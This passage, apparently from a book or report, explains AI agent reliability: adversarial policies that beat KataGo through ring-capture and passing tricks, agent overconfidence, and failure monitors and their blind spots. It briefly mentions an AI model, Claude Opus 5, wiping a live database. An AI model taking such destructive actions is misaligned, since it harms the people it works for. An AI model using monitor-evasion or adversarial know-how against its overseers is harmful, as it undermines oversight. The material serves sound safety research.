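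These studies cannot divide chess skill into a share for recognition and a share for search, because players also recognise patterns in the positions they imagine. In Gobet's computer model of this process, at roughly grandmaster level, 85 percent of the moves examined while looking ahead came from stored chunks or larger stored structures, and 15 percent from general rules. Giving players less time therefore reduces both recognition and search.

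The smothered mate experiments directly tested what happens when a player's first idea is wrong, which average blunder rates don't show. Most players below grandmaster level missed the shorter mate even with no time limit.

### How a Go program looks ahead

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo combines recognition and search in a way that researchers can inspect. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes how KataGo works.

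KataGo's neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. It learned both from games that KataGo played against itself. This is the recognition part, and on its own it already plays about as well as a top professional. The search part then builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each addition is called a visit. At every branch, the program follows whichever move *c* has the highest score:

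score(*c*) = *V*(*c*) + α × *P*(*c*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*c*))

*V*(*c*) is the network's average win estimate over all positions examined after that move, and *P*(*c*) is the probability the network gave the move. *N* is the number of visits so far to all moves from this position, *n*(*c*) is the number of visits to this move, and α is a constant that controls how widely the program explores. When the opponent is to move, the program uses the mirror image of this rule. When the search ends, the program favours the move with the most visits.

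*P* can greatly affect how long the program takes to try a move. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are two moves and α is 1. The obvious move has an average value of 0.95, and the program assumes a value of 0.75 for a move it has not tried. The program tries the other move after 17 visits if the network gives it a probability of 10 percent, but only after about 42,000 if the network gives it 0.1 percent.

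Even then, trying the other move may not help. Suppose the obvious move loses because it leaves a large group to die, and the other move would save the group. If the network wrongly rates the group as safe, it gives high values to the positions after the obvious move, so the program still chooses that move. Searching thousands of positions doesn't correct the mistake, because the same misjudgment affects all of them.

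The exception is when the search reaches the end of a game. The program then uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

Wang and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of it. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but had to play by the ordinary rules.

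Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing while it was behind on points, then passed as well to end the game. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo's network without search. When KataGo used eight visits per move, the adversary won 15 percent of games, and a more compute-intensive version that predicted KataGo's search won 88 percent. At 32 visits, neither version was a threat. A little search probably worked so well here because two passes end the game, so KataGo's search soon reached the real result.

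Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing too early and trained another adversary. This one lured KataGo into building a large group that looped round some of the adversary's stones and joined up with itself. The adversary surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. The attack also worked on the ordinary version of KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
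| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Increasing the search to ten million visits, about 2,400 times as many, prevented only about a quarter of its defeats. Searching that much takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99 percent for most of a typical lost game. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the adversary captured the ring. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it did not beat KataGo by being a better player.

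A person can carry out the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public server, without computer help. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

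### Three defences and a later attempt

People can easily stop the attack by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring itself is in danger, and a novice can learn to do this quickly. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether a program could also learn this defense.

For the first defence, KataGo's developer had begun setting up a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 percent, with the attack already under way. The second defence was developed over nine rounds. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.

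For the third defence, the researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that its network learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule failed on large groups.

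They then trained a new adversary against each defended program. The last column compares the computing power used to train the adversary, including the earlier versions it was built from, with that used to train the program.

| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's wins | Adversary's training compared with program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Practice positions | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
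| Nine-round arms race | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is high because the transformer program had very little training by KataGo's standards. Its defeat suggests that convolution was not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play training is the cause, since a program that only plays against copies of itself may never have to learn about rings.

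The first two defences worked against attacks the programs had already seen. After training on practice positions, KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary. In the arms race, each improved version soon won more than 95 percent of its games against the adversary it had just trained on. But the programs failed again when new adversaries changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it, differences a person would hardly notice. The programs had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea, just as an agent's memory can hold a correct answer without the reason for it. The arms race also weakened ordinary play. The final program lost 66 percent of its games to the original KataGo when both used 4,096 visits.

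More search did defeat one of the new attacks. An adversary that beat the arms-race program in 81 percent of games at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, this adversary first leads the program into shapes that are efficient in normal games. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about the research, suspects that such attacks delay the collapse so that it lies just too far ahead for the network to predict. If so, a deeper search could reach the collapse without relying on the network's prediction.

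Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. They played 720 games against the original adversary, starting from 24 positions in which a ring had already formed. The mixed network lost 24 percent of them, compared with 70 percent for a purely convolutional one. However, they did not train a new adversary against it, and Tseng's defences had also looked good against the old one. The result therefore shows that the mixed network judges rings better, but not that it would withstand an adversary trained to beat it.

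### Agents that settle on one approach too soon

A Go program searches by simulating moves, whereas an agent with tools can often try something and see what happens. That should make it easier for the agent to discover that its first idea is wrong. *ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 tasks whose rules the agent had to discover. In one kind of task, the agent has up to 200 steps to turn on a set of lights connected by hidden logical rules, so switching one may change others. The other kinds involve trading shares, running a power grid and repairing a software project whose packages depend on one another.

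Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the strongest model on the lights, solving 44 percent of them on average, compared with 82 percent for people. When told the rules, the leading models solved nearly every one, so they could use the rules but often failed to find them. Most models gained little from further steps after an early period of exploration.

Xu and colleagues read through 47 of Gemini's failed runs to find out why. A run could have more than one fault.

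| Fault | Runs (of 47) |
|---|---|
| Explored too little and settled early on a poor approach | 38 |
| Found useful evidence but later failed to use it | 27 |
| Repeated actions that had already failed | 13 |
| Could not form a plan | 2 |

In most of these runs, the agent could have gathered evidence against its approach but did not. Extra steps cannot correct a wrong first impression if the agent uses them all to act on it. The chess players who believed they were looking for a shorter mate had the same problem.

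These counts come from one model and depend on the researchers' interpretation of its behaviour. The setup may also have made the agents perform worse, because they could see their past actions and the results but not their earlier reasoning. A similar restriction held back models on ARC-AGI-3. Gemini did better than people at the power grid, however, succeeding in 30 percent of attempts compared with 25 percent for people. The results are good evidence that a capable agent can stop exploring too soon, but newer agents may do so less often.

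### What the search has to reach

Search corrects a wrong first impression when it reaches evidence that does not depend on that impression. KataGo avoided the passing trick because a short search reached finished games, whose results do not depend on the network's judgment. It seldom avoided the ring because the capture lay many moves ahead, and until the search got that far, KataGo had to rely on the network's judgment that the group was safe. Reasoning has similarly mixed effects in language models. It greatly reduced GPT-5's illegal moves on random chessboards, where the model could apply the rules, but it sometimes led models in MedEinst to disregard the decisive detail in a patient's history.

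This suggests that anyone deciding whether to give an agent more time could ask whether it will use that time to check its first impression against new information. Suppose the housing association's agent again mistakes a heat pump fault for a boiler that needs a reset. It could spend ten times as long on the message, imagine what the tenant will do next, and ask a second copy of the same model to review its answer, but each step would probably start from the assumption that the tenant has a boiler. Looking up the heating system in the property records takes one step and could prove that assumption wrong.

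The check also has to come before the agent stops considering other explanations. OdysseyArena's agents received accurate feedback after every action and still failed, because they had stopped testing other ideas. An operator who wants the benefit of search may have to require certain lookups, or require the agent to test at least one rival explanation before committing to one.

### Accidents and attacks

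Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weaknesses by training a program to look for them. Go players had used KataGo for training and analysis since 2019, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws earlier. Ordinary opponents try to play well, and good play rarely produces a giant ring with enemy stones inside. The 97 percent win rate therefore gives almost no information about how often KataGo would fail in a normal game, and it should not be read as the failure rate of AI agents in everyday use.

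The long period without trouble did not mean that the program was safe from attack. Suppose an agent that pays invoices mishandles an unusual layout that appears in one in a million documents. A company that processes 10,000 invoices a year would wait a century, on average, for the first mistake. But a fraudster who discovers the layout can use it immediately and repeatedly. The average error rate is therefore a reasonable guide to the risk of accidental mistakes, but it is useless for estimating the risk of attack.

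Attackers may not need access to the agent they want to fool. The adversary trained on KataGo won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, without having practised against either. People who understood its strategy did far better, and have since used it against several leading programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. An agent that reads emails or web pages from strangers is similarly exposed, because someone else can choose the situations it meets. If a false match is possible, an attacker can take as long as they like to find it, while the agent has to notice it within a single task.

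## Whether an agent's confidence falls when it is out of its depth

An agent that became less sure in an unfamiliar situation could stop and ask for help before doing harm. Kahneman doubted that people's confidence is a good guide to when they need help. An AI model's confidence is easier to study than a person's, because researchers can calculate it from the model's internal scores or ask the model for it at every step of a task.

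### More certain as the input gets stranger

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs. It gives each class a score, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The highest probability serves as its confidence. With two classes, only the gap *g* between the scores matters:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*g*</sup>)

A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, and a gap of 1 gives 73 percent.

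Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence of a very common type of classifier approaches certainty as inputs move far from the training data. This classifier is a neural network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores change linearly with the input.

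Multiplying all of an input's numbers by a larger and larger factor moves the input outward in a straight line, from region to region. For an image, this makes every pixel proportionally brighter. The input can't return to a region it has left, because a straight line between any two points in a region stays inside that region. Since there are finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the score gap grows at a constant rate as the factor increases.

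Suppose the gap is 1 at some point on this line, so the confidence is 73 percent. Five times further out, the gap is about 5 and the confidence is over 99 percent, even though the classifier has no new evidence for its answer and the input has only moved further from all the training data.

The proof holds for almost every direction and assumes only that no two classes have scores that change in exactly the same way. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only makes the effect appear farther from the training data. The effect is specific to this design, and Hein and his co-authors also proved that a network which scores inputs by their distance from stored examples gives every class nearly equal probability when an input is far from all of those examples.

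Real images have a maximum brightness, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them. The researchers therefore also measured how confident two handwritten-digit classifiers were on valid images that didn't show digits. They trained one in the ordinary way and the other to give all ten digits equal confidence when it saw random noise, including noise adjusted to be as misleading as possible. The table gives each classifier's average confidence.

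| Images | Ordinary training | Trained to be unsure about noise |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99% | 99% |
| Handwritten letters | 82% | 75% |
| Clothing | 65% | 24% |
| Random noise | 46% | 10% |

Confidence fell on the wrong kinds of image, even with ordinary training. It fell least on letters, which look most like digits, and the special training hardly changed that. A classifier for photographs of ten kinds of object did worse, averaging 80 percent confidence on pictures of house numbers. A confidence cut-off low enough to accept 95 percent of the proper photographs would also have accepted 78 percent of the house numbers.

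### What carries over to language models

The straight-line result does not transfer directly to language models, for two reasons. A language model reads words from a fixed vocabulary, and a sentence cannot be multiplied by five the way a numerical input can. Language models also contain layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard size. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that one such step anywhere in a network keeps its output within a fixed limit, however far the input lies from the training data. Their proof covers infinitely wide networks, and small real networks behaved as it predicts. Confidence can still be high when the scores are limited, because a gap between scores that stops growing at 5 still gives 99 percent confidence.

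On realistic inputs, confidence often falls as the inputs become less familiar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight datasets, including one of product reviews. As the inputs grew less like the training data, the outputs drifted towards the answer a network would give without seeing the input, which is roughly the average of the training answers. For a classifier with many equally common classes, that means low confidence. The researchers traced the drift to the later layers, where an unusual input matches the learned weights poorly, so its signal shrinks and the network's built-in constants dominate the output. They found exceptions, such as images deliberately altered to fool the network, and they could not say exactly when the drift occurs.

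Language models seem to have a similar fallback. According to *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), a model asked about an unfamiliar subject defaults to the response it learned for unfamiliar examples in its final training. It guesses if that training rewarded guesses on those examples, and declines to answer if it rewarded "I don't know". Developers can therefore train a model to be cautious about unfamiliar questions.

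This does not help when the question looks familiar. Kang and colleagues assumed that the right answer to a given input stays the same, and the housing association's switch to heat pumps breaks that assumption. Because the agent's weights are fixed, a report of "no hot water and a clicking noise" produces the same confidence as before the switch, apart from random variation. The agent's confidence can fall only if its input changes, for example because someone has added a note about the new heating.

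A model can change its behaviour when its confidence is low. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that, in 11,000 trials with factual questions, a model's confidence predicted its behaviour considerably better than the difficulty of the questions did. It is not yet settled whether a model's confidence falls when it should.

### Coding agents that expected to succeed

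*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three leading models of the time. Each attempted 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose solutions change an average of 107 lines of code across about four files. A second agent running on the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run it.

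The researchers collected estimates before the work started, at three points during it, and after it ended. They also tried a version of the final review in which the agent had to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| Average estimate | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
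| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After finishing | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After finishing, told to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

After finishing the tasks, all three models overestimated their success rate by at least a factor of two. An operator could correct for that by subtracting a fixed amount, but the estimates were also poor at telling good work from bad. Their AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, was between 0.51 and 0.58 after the work and slightly higher for every model before it, at 0.53 to 0.64. With only 100 tasks, the difference could be chance, though it is odd that seeing the solution did not help.

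One task, adding a new dark-mode setting to a web browser, suggests why. Beforehand, the agent estimated a 45 percent chance of success because it did not know the exact name that the browser's underlying software used for the setting. That gap in its knowledge was not apparent in the finished code, which looked tidy and plausible. The reviewing agent gave the code an 82 percent chance of success, but it failed.

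The agents' confidence estimates fell during most runs, so a drop was not a useful warning of failure. Claude's estimate fell in 97 percent of its runs, and it fell slightly further in the runs that succeeded than in those that failed. GPT's fell in 71 percent of runs, with no relation to the outcome. An operator who stopped the work whenever confidence fell would have lost most of the good solutions.

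Asking the reviewer to look for bugs helped in some cases. One patch added a single line so that a library catalogue would return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85 percent chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data further, found that a later function would drop the identifier, and gave the patch, which did fail, a 25 percent chance. For Claude and Gemini, the instruction lowered estimates more on failures than on successes, and the AUROC rose to 0.64 and 0.57, although neither gain was statistically significant. For GPT, it lowered both by about the same amount, so the reviewer became less confident but no better at telling failures from successes. A simple statistical correction of the ordinary estimates worked much better for GPT than asking for bugs, which also cost more than twice as much per task.

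Asking several models instead of one does not easily make the predictions more reliable. On 87 percent of the tasks, all three models agreed before starting work on whether they would succeed, but only 13 percent of these shared predictions were right.

The tasks were hard but not necessarily unfamiliar. An agent may recognise every part of a job and still fail to coordinate changes in four files. The study therefore shows that these models misjudged their chances on difficult work, but it does not measure how their confidence changes when a familiar pattern stops applying, though the dark-mode case comes close.

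### A useful signal that comes at the end

An agent's confidence can be a useful sign of whether its answer is right. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer difficult research questions by searching the web and reading pages, in up to 80 steps. The study tested five models on three sets of questions and asked for a confidence figure at every step. At the last step, this figure separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85.

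Halfway through a run, it was no better than 0.60, and neither were any of the four measures calculated from the probabilities of the words the agents wrote. Combining the measures did not help, and all of them were still below 0.70 when a run was 90 percent complete.

Li and colleagues attribute this to changes of direction. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with confidence of 70 and then 65 percent. It then searched for the laureate instead, at 60 percent, and next combined the two clues, at 55 percent. That search led to the right man, Francis L. Bartels, and confidence rose to 95 percent. Confidence was lowest just before the agent found him because the earlier figures applied to lines of search that it then dropped.

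The agents often changed direction during a run. The researchers searched the agents' reasoning for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and found them in 87 percent of runs on one set of questions, with an average of 8.5 per run. Confidence had almost no relation to the outcome before the last change of direction, but a moderate relation five steps after it.

Harder questions cause more changes of direction and might also make confidence less informative, so Li and colleagues checked one model's runs on easy, medium and hard questions separately. On the hard questions, the AUROC rose from 0.49 just before the last change to 0.74 five steps after it, and it rose similarly on the easy and medium ones. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the pattern. But steps after the last change are also nearer the end of the run, when the agent has more evidence, which could explain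 part of the rise. Someone watching a run also can't know whether a change of direction will be the last.

The wording of the question may also be a cause. The main prompt asked how likely the next step was to find useful information, not whether the final answer would be right. The researchers tested one model with two other prompts that did ask about the final answer, and confidence was still weak early and strong at the end.

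The signal appeared earlier in coding agents. On command-line tasks, three of the models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. The coding agents changed direction less often, perhaps because a command that alters files is harder to abandon than a search.

These results are far better than those of Kaddour and colleagues, who also studied coding. The models and tasks differed, but the agents in the command-line tests also ran their commands and saw what happened, while Kaddour's reviewers could only read. A research agent gets a similar check when it finds a person who fits every clue. Confidence may be informative mainly when it reflects a test the agent's answer could have failed.

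Even the final confidence figure was too high on average. An operator who flagged every answer with confidence below 90 percent would have caught 76 percent of the wrong answers, and 88 percent of the flagged answers would have been wrong. The other 24 percent of wrong answers had confidence of 90 percent or more.

Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish, then starting again if its final confidence is low. For the same number of steps, this produced more right answers than making the agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence dropped. Starting again works here because the agent's web searches don't change anything. A warning at the last step would have come too late to save the live database that Claude Opus 5 wiped.

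### Training an agent to predict its own failure

If confidence is poor early on, perhaps developers can improve it by training. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded small agents for stating, at every step, how likely they were to succeed in the end. With *c* for the stated confidence and *Y* equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, the basic reward is:

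reward = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)<sup>2</sup>

Under this formula, an agent gets its highest average score by stating its real chance of success. If that chance is 20 percent, an agent that always states 80 percent scores 0.96 when it succeeds and 0.36 when it fails, an average of 0.48. If it states 20 percent instead, it averages 0.84, the highest average it can get.

In simulated household tasks, the trained agents' confidence over the first three steps predicted success with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79, compared with 0.69 before training. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate, fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12. Much of that drop came from the agent learning that it usually fails, as training lowered its average confidence from 48 percent to between 8 and 16 percent. It succeeded in only a fifth of its runs, and because failed runs last longer,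 only 6 percent of all steps belonged to successful runs.

A single AUROC combines two abilities that Hathidara also measured separately. One is knowing which tasks the agent tends to fail, and the other is telling a good attempt at a task from a bad attempt at the same task. Training improved the first ability, and the trained agents gave more informative confidence figures with their first action, before they had seen any result. The AUROC for the second ability was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, which was not a reliable gain.

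An agent that has learned which tasks it tends to fail has learned more patterns, in this case about its own record. These should help with hard tasks of a known kind, but they would not help with a task that looks like one of its easy ones and has a different solution, because its record on the easy ones is good.

The study did not test whether the skill carries over to new kinds of task. Hathidara got broadly similar results in a second environment, a text adventure game, but trained an agent from the start for that game. There, the agent did get better at judging its own attempts in the first few steps. Hathidara could not rule out that this was because it gave a confidence figure more consistently after training.

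### Calculating confidence from the whole run

Another approach calculates confidence from the record of an agent's run, without changing the agent. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, computed 48 features from the probabilities of the words an agent had written, such as how much the probabilities varied within a step and how they changed between the first step and the last. They fitted a simple formula that estimates the chance of success from these features.

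They also applied formulas fitted on one kind of task to other kinds, which makes this the most direct test of whether improvements in confidence estimates hold when the task changes. The table compares each transferred formula with one fitted on runs of the new task.

| Fitted on | Applied to | Calibration error, borrowed | Calibration error, own | AUROC, borrowed | AUROC, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
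| Simple factual questions | Questions that combine several facts | 7 points | 8 points | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Simple factual questions | Graduate-level science | 30 points | 10 points | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Multiple-choice exam | Short questions needing a strategy | 3 points | 6 points | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Multiple-choice exam | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 50 points | 3 points | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Seven sets of questions together | GAIA (tasks with planning and tools) | 12 points | 14 points | 0.65 | 0.69 |

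The borrowed formulas worked well on similar tasks and badly on some others. On Humanity's Last Exam, the calibration error rose to 50 points while the AUROC stayed the same. The formula still ranked the runs as well as one made for the exam, but its confidence estimates were far too high overall. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a difference in the style of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that agents fail the expert questions much more often, and a formula fitted on an easier exam cannot account for that.

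The most encouraging result is that the formula fitted on seven sets of questions was slightly better calibrated on GAIA than a formula made for GAIA. Its AUROC of 0.65 is still modest. The features also include the last step, so in this form the method can only be used on finished runs, not to interrupt a run in progress.

Results for models that answer single questions are also mixed. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a training method that made a model less confident and cut its calibration error on new data from 47 points to 25. However, the model's confidence became slightly worse at distinguishing correct answers from mistakes, with AUROC falling from 0.66 to 0.61. Further training that rewarded higher confidence in correct answers than in wrong ones helped. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*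 (2026) reports that confidence estimates read from a model's internal signals did not carry over consistently between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

Two other results are more favourable. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) reports that one model's calibration collapsed when it moved from using tools to answering science questions, and that training on measured success rates prevented this. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports that a separate model trained to judge the main model's confidence in mathematics was also useful for factual questions. This separate model was less reliable when later training had made larger changes to the main model's internal signals. Developers often retrain agents, and *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) says it is an open question how well confidence signals remain reliable after such changes.

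### Hard tasks and unfamiliar ones

In most of these studies, a new kind of task means a different set of questions, usually harder or on another subject. Confidence may fall on these questions, because difficulty has detectable effects on a model's answers. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) compared several signals with how often a range of models got each problem wrong. Harder problems tended to produce longer solutions and answers that changed from one attempt to the next.

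A false match would probably produce the opposite signs. If the housing association's agent received the heat pump message ten times, it might recommend a boiler reset every time, in one short sentence each. Every signal used to detect a hard problem would then make this one look easy. The chess players who missed the shorter mate similarly stopped searching after a few seconds.

Researchers can measure unfamiliarity separately when the words are what is unfamiliar. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025), models gave invented place names roughly a tenth of the probability they gave real ones. Places from fiction scored nearly as high as real places, so the measure reflects whether a name appeared in the model's training data, not whether the place exists. It might flag a message that named an unknown brand of heat pump, but it would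 not flag one about cold water and a clicking noise, because those words are familiar.

A direct test would need pairs of tasks that look alike and are equally hard, where one changed fact makes the usual answer wrong in one of them. The pat
histories in MedEinst come close to this design. If researchers asked for a probability for each disease, they could see whether a model that repeats the original diagnosis on the altered case at least becomes less sure of it. An operator could treat a drop of 20 points on the altered cases as a warning. If confidence stayed level, it would give the operator no warning, even if the agent was well calibrated on ordinary patients.

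## How operators can detect an unfamiliar situation

When an agent misreads a situation but stays confident, its own reports don't warn the operator. A monitor might, because it can measure things the agent doesn't report. For example, it can compare the agent's internal signals with those from past runs, or check whether the last action had its usual effect. Most monitors turn their measurements into a single number, called a score, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

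### Distance from familiar examples

A neural network converts each input into a long list of numbers before it produces an answer, and inputs that it treats alike get similar lists. A monitor can keep the lists from the training examples and measure how far a new one lies from them. One simple version averages the distance to the nearest few stored lists. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, allows for how much the numbers normally vary:

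distance<sup>2</sup> = (*e* − *μ*)<sup>T</sup> *Σ*<sup>−1</sup> (*e* − *μ*)

Here *e* is the new list, *μ* is the average list for one class of training examples, and *Σ* measures how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. If the list held only one number, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, an input of 16 would be three standard deviations from the average and score 3², or 9. The monitor repeats the calculation for every class and keeps the smallest result.

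Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this approach has a flaw that no adjustment can remove. They trained a network to sort photographs into aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training gave the network no reason to separate dogs from cats, so both produced nearly the same internal numbers. The Mahalanobis distance distinguished dogs from familiar photographs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

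Their general objection is that distance shows whether an input produces unusual internal numbers, not whether it comes from a different source than the training data. They object to using a classifier's uncertainty for a similar reason. A network can give a low-confidence label to a familiar kind of photograph because it contains two objects, and a high-confidence label to a picture of something new. In tests of 14 image networks, confidence thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar pictures also accepted, on average, more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones.

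The usual fixes have limits too. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise pictures of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then classed bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Training another network to give low confidence on unusual pictures made it over 10 percent less accurate on altered versions of familiar ones. Larger networks do better, but even one trained on internet-scale data confused some new kinds of picture with familiar ones.

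These results show that an operator can't rely on distance alone, although it does detect many inputs that differ greatly from the training data. Even a perfect test of the critics' question, whether an input came from a different source, would flag harmless unusual inputs and miss the tenant's ordinary-looking message about a heat pump. The altered cases in MedEinst probably also lay close to the originals, although nobody measured the distance.

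### Disagreement among separately trained models

Another approach is to train several models separately and compare their answers. Where training examples were plentiful, the models should have learned much the same thing. Where examples were scarce, each model has to extrapolate, and they may do so differently. The standard measure subtracts the models' own doubts from their combined doubt:

disagreement = *H*(average prediction) − average of *H*(each prediction)

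*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For two possible answers, it ranges from 0 bits when the answer is certain to 1 bit when both are equally likely. Suppose one model gives a 90 percent chance that a tenant's fault is in the boiler and another gives 10 percent. Their average is 50 percent, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is 0.53 bits. If both models had given 50 percent, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero. The measure therefore distinguishes cases where every model's prediction is uncertain from cases where the models learned different things.

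Li and colleagues object that models become more alike as the amount of familiar training data grows, which leaves less disagreement to detect. When they estimated the range of plausible final layers for an image network, unfamiliar pictures became harder to detect as the training set grew. Their experiment varied only the final layer of one network rather than training several networks from scratch, but the same reasoning applies to both.

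A more practical obstacle is the extra computation, since every added model needs training and has to run alongside the agent. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) left this method out of their comparison of robot monitors in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* for that reason, and because a method that needs less computation had beaten it in earlier work. Developers still use it on a small scale. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) includes a monitor that tracks how far three robot controllers disagree about where to move.

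Disagreement between models can't reveal a false match that they all share. If the housing association trained five models on its boiler records, all five would probably recommend a reset for the heat pump. The three coding models that Kaddour and colleagues studied also tended to make the same wrong predictions.

### Setting the threshold

A score is no use until the operator decides how high is too high. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from past successes, with a limit on false alarms. The operator collects *n* successful runs that the monitor did not train on, records the highest score in each, and chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate α. The threshold is the *k*-th smallest of these scores, where

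*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The surgical robot study used 19 successful runs and an α of 5 percent, so *k* was 20 × 0.95 = 19 and the threshold was the highest of the 19 scores. If a new successful run is like the others, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 20, so its chance of coming out highest is one in 20. With only 18 runs, *k* would still be 19, and no threshold could guarantee a rate of 5 percent.

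Taking the highest score in each run matters because a monitor has many chances to raise a false alarm during a long run. With an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each step, a monitor would raise at least one in 64 percent of successful 20-step runs.

The calculation assumes exchangeability, which means that the order of the new run and the old ones could change without affecting the odds. A change in conditions breaks this assumption, so the guarantee can fail when the operator needs it. If the change makes harmless runs look unusual, the monitor raises more false alarms. If the change doesn't affect the scores, as the switch to heat pumps probably wouldn't, the monitor raises no alarm. The guarantee also doesn't cover missed failures, so even a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

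### Tests on robots

Some of the best tests of these methods use robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations, because researchers can repeat a task many times and label each run a success or a failure.

Xu and colleagues' monitor, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successes. In its most consistent version, a network learns to convert familiar camera images and arm positions into random noise of a standard size. An unfamiliar scene tends to produce noise that is too large, and its squared size is the score. The threshold changes during the task:

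threshold at time *t* = *μ*<sub>*t*</sub> + *h*<sub>*t*</sub>

The average score *μ*<sub>*t*</sub> at each moment comes from one group of successful runs. The margin *h*<sub>*t*</sub> comes from a second group of successful runs and is based on how far those runs differ from that average.

The researchers tried several scores for detecting failures on four simulated tasks, such as fitting a square nut onto a peg, and two real ones, folding a towel and wiping up a spill. The best score in each test averaged about 76 percent balanced accuracy in simulation and 74 percent on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged as failures. So 76 percent could mean catching 57 percent of failures with 5 percent false alarms, or 76 percent with 24 percent. These figures also overstate the accuracy an operator could expect, because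 the best score was picked after each test and an operator has to choose one beforehand.

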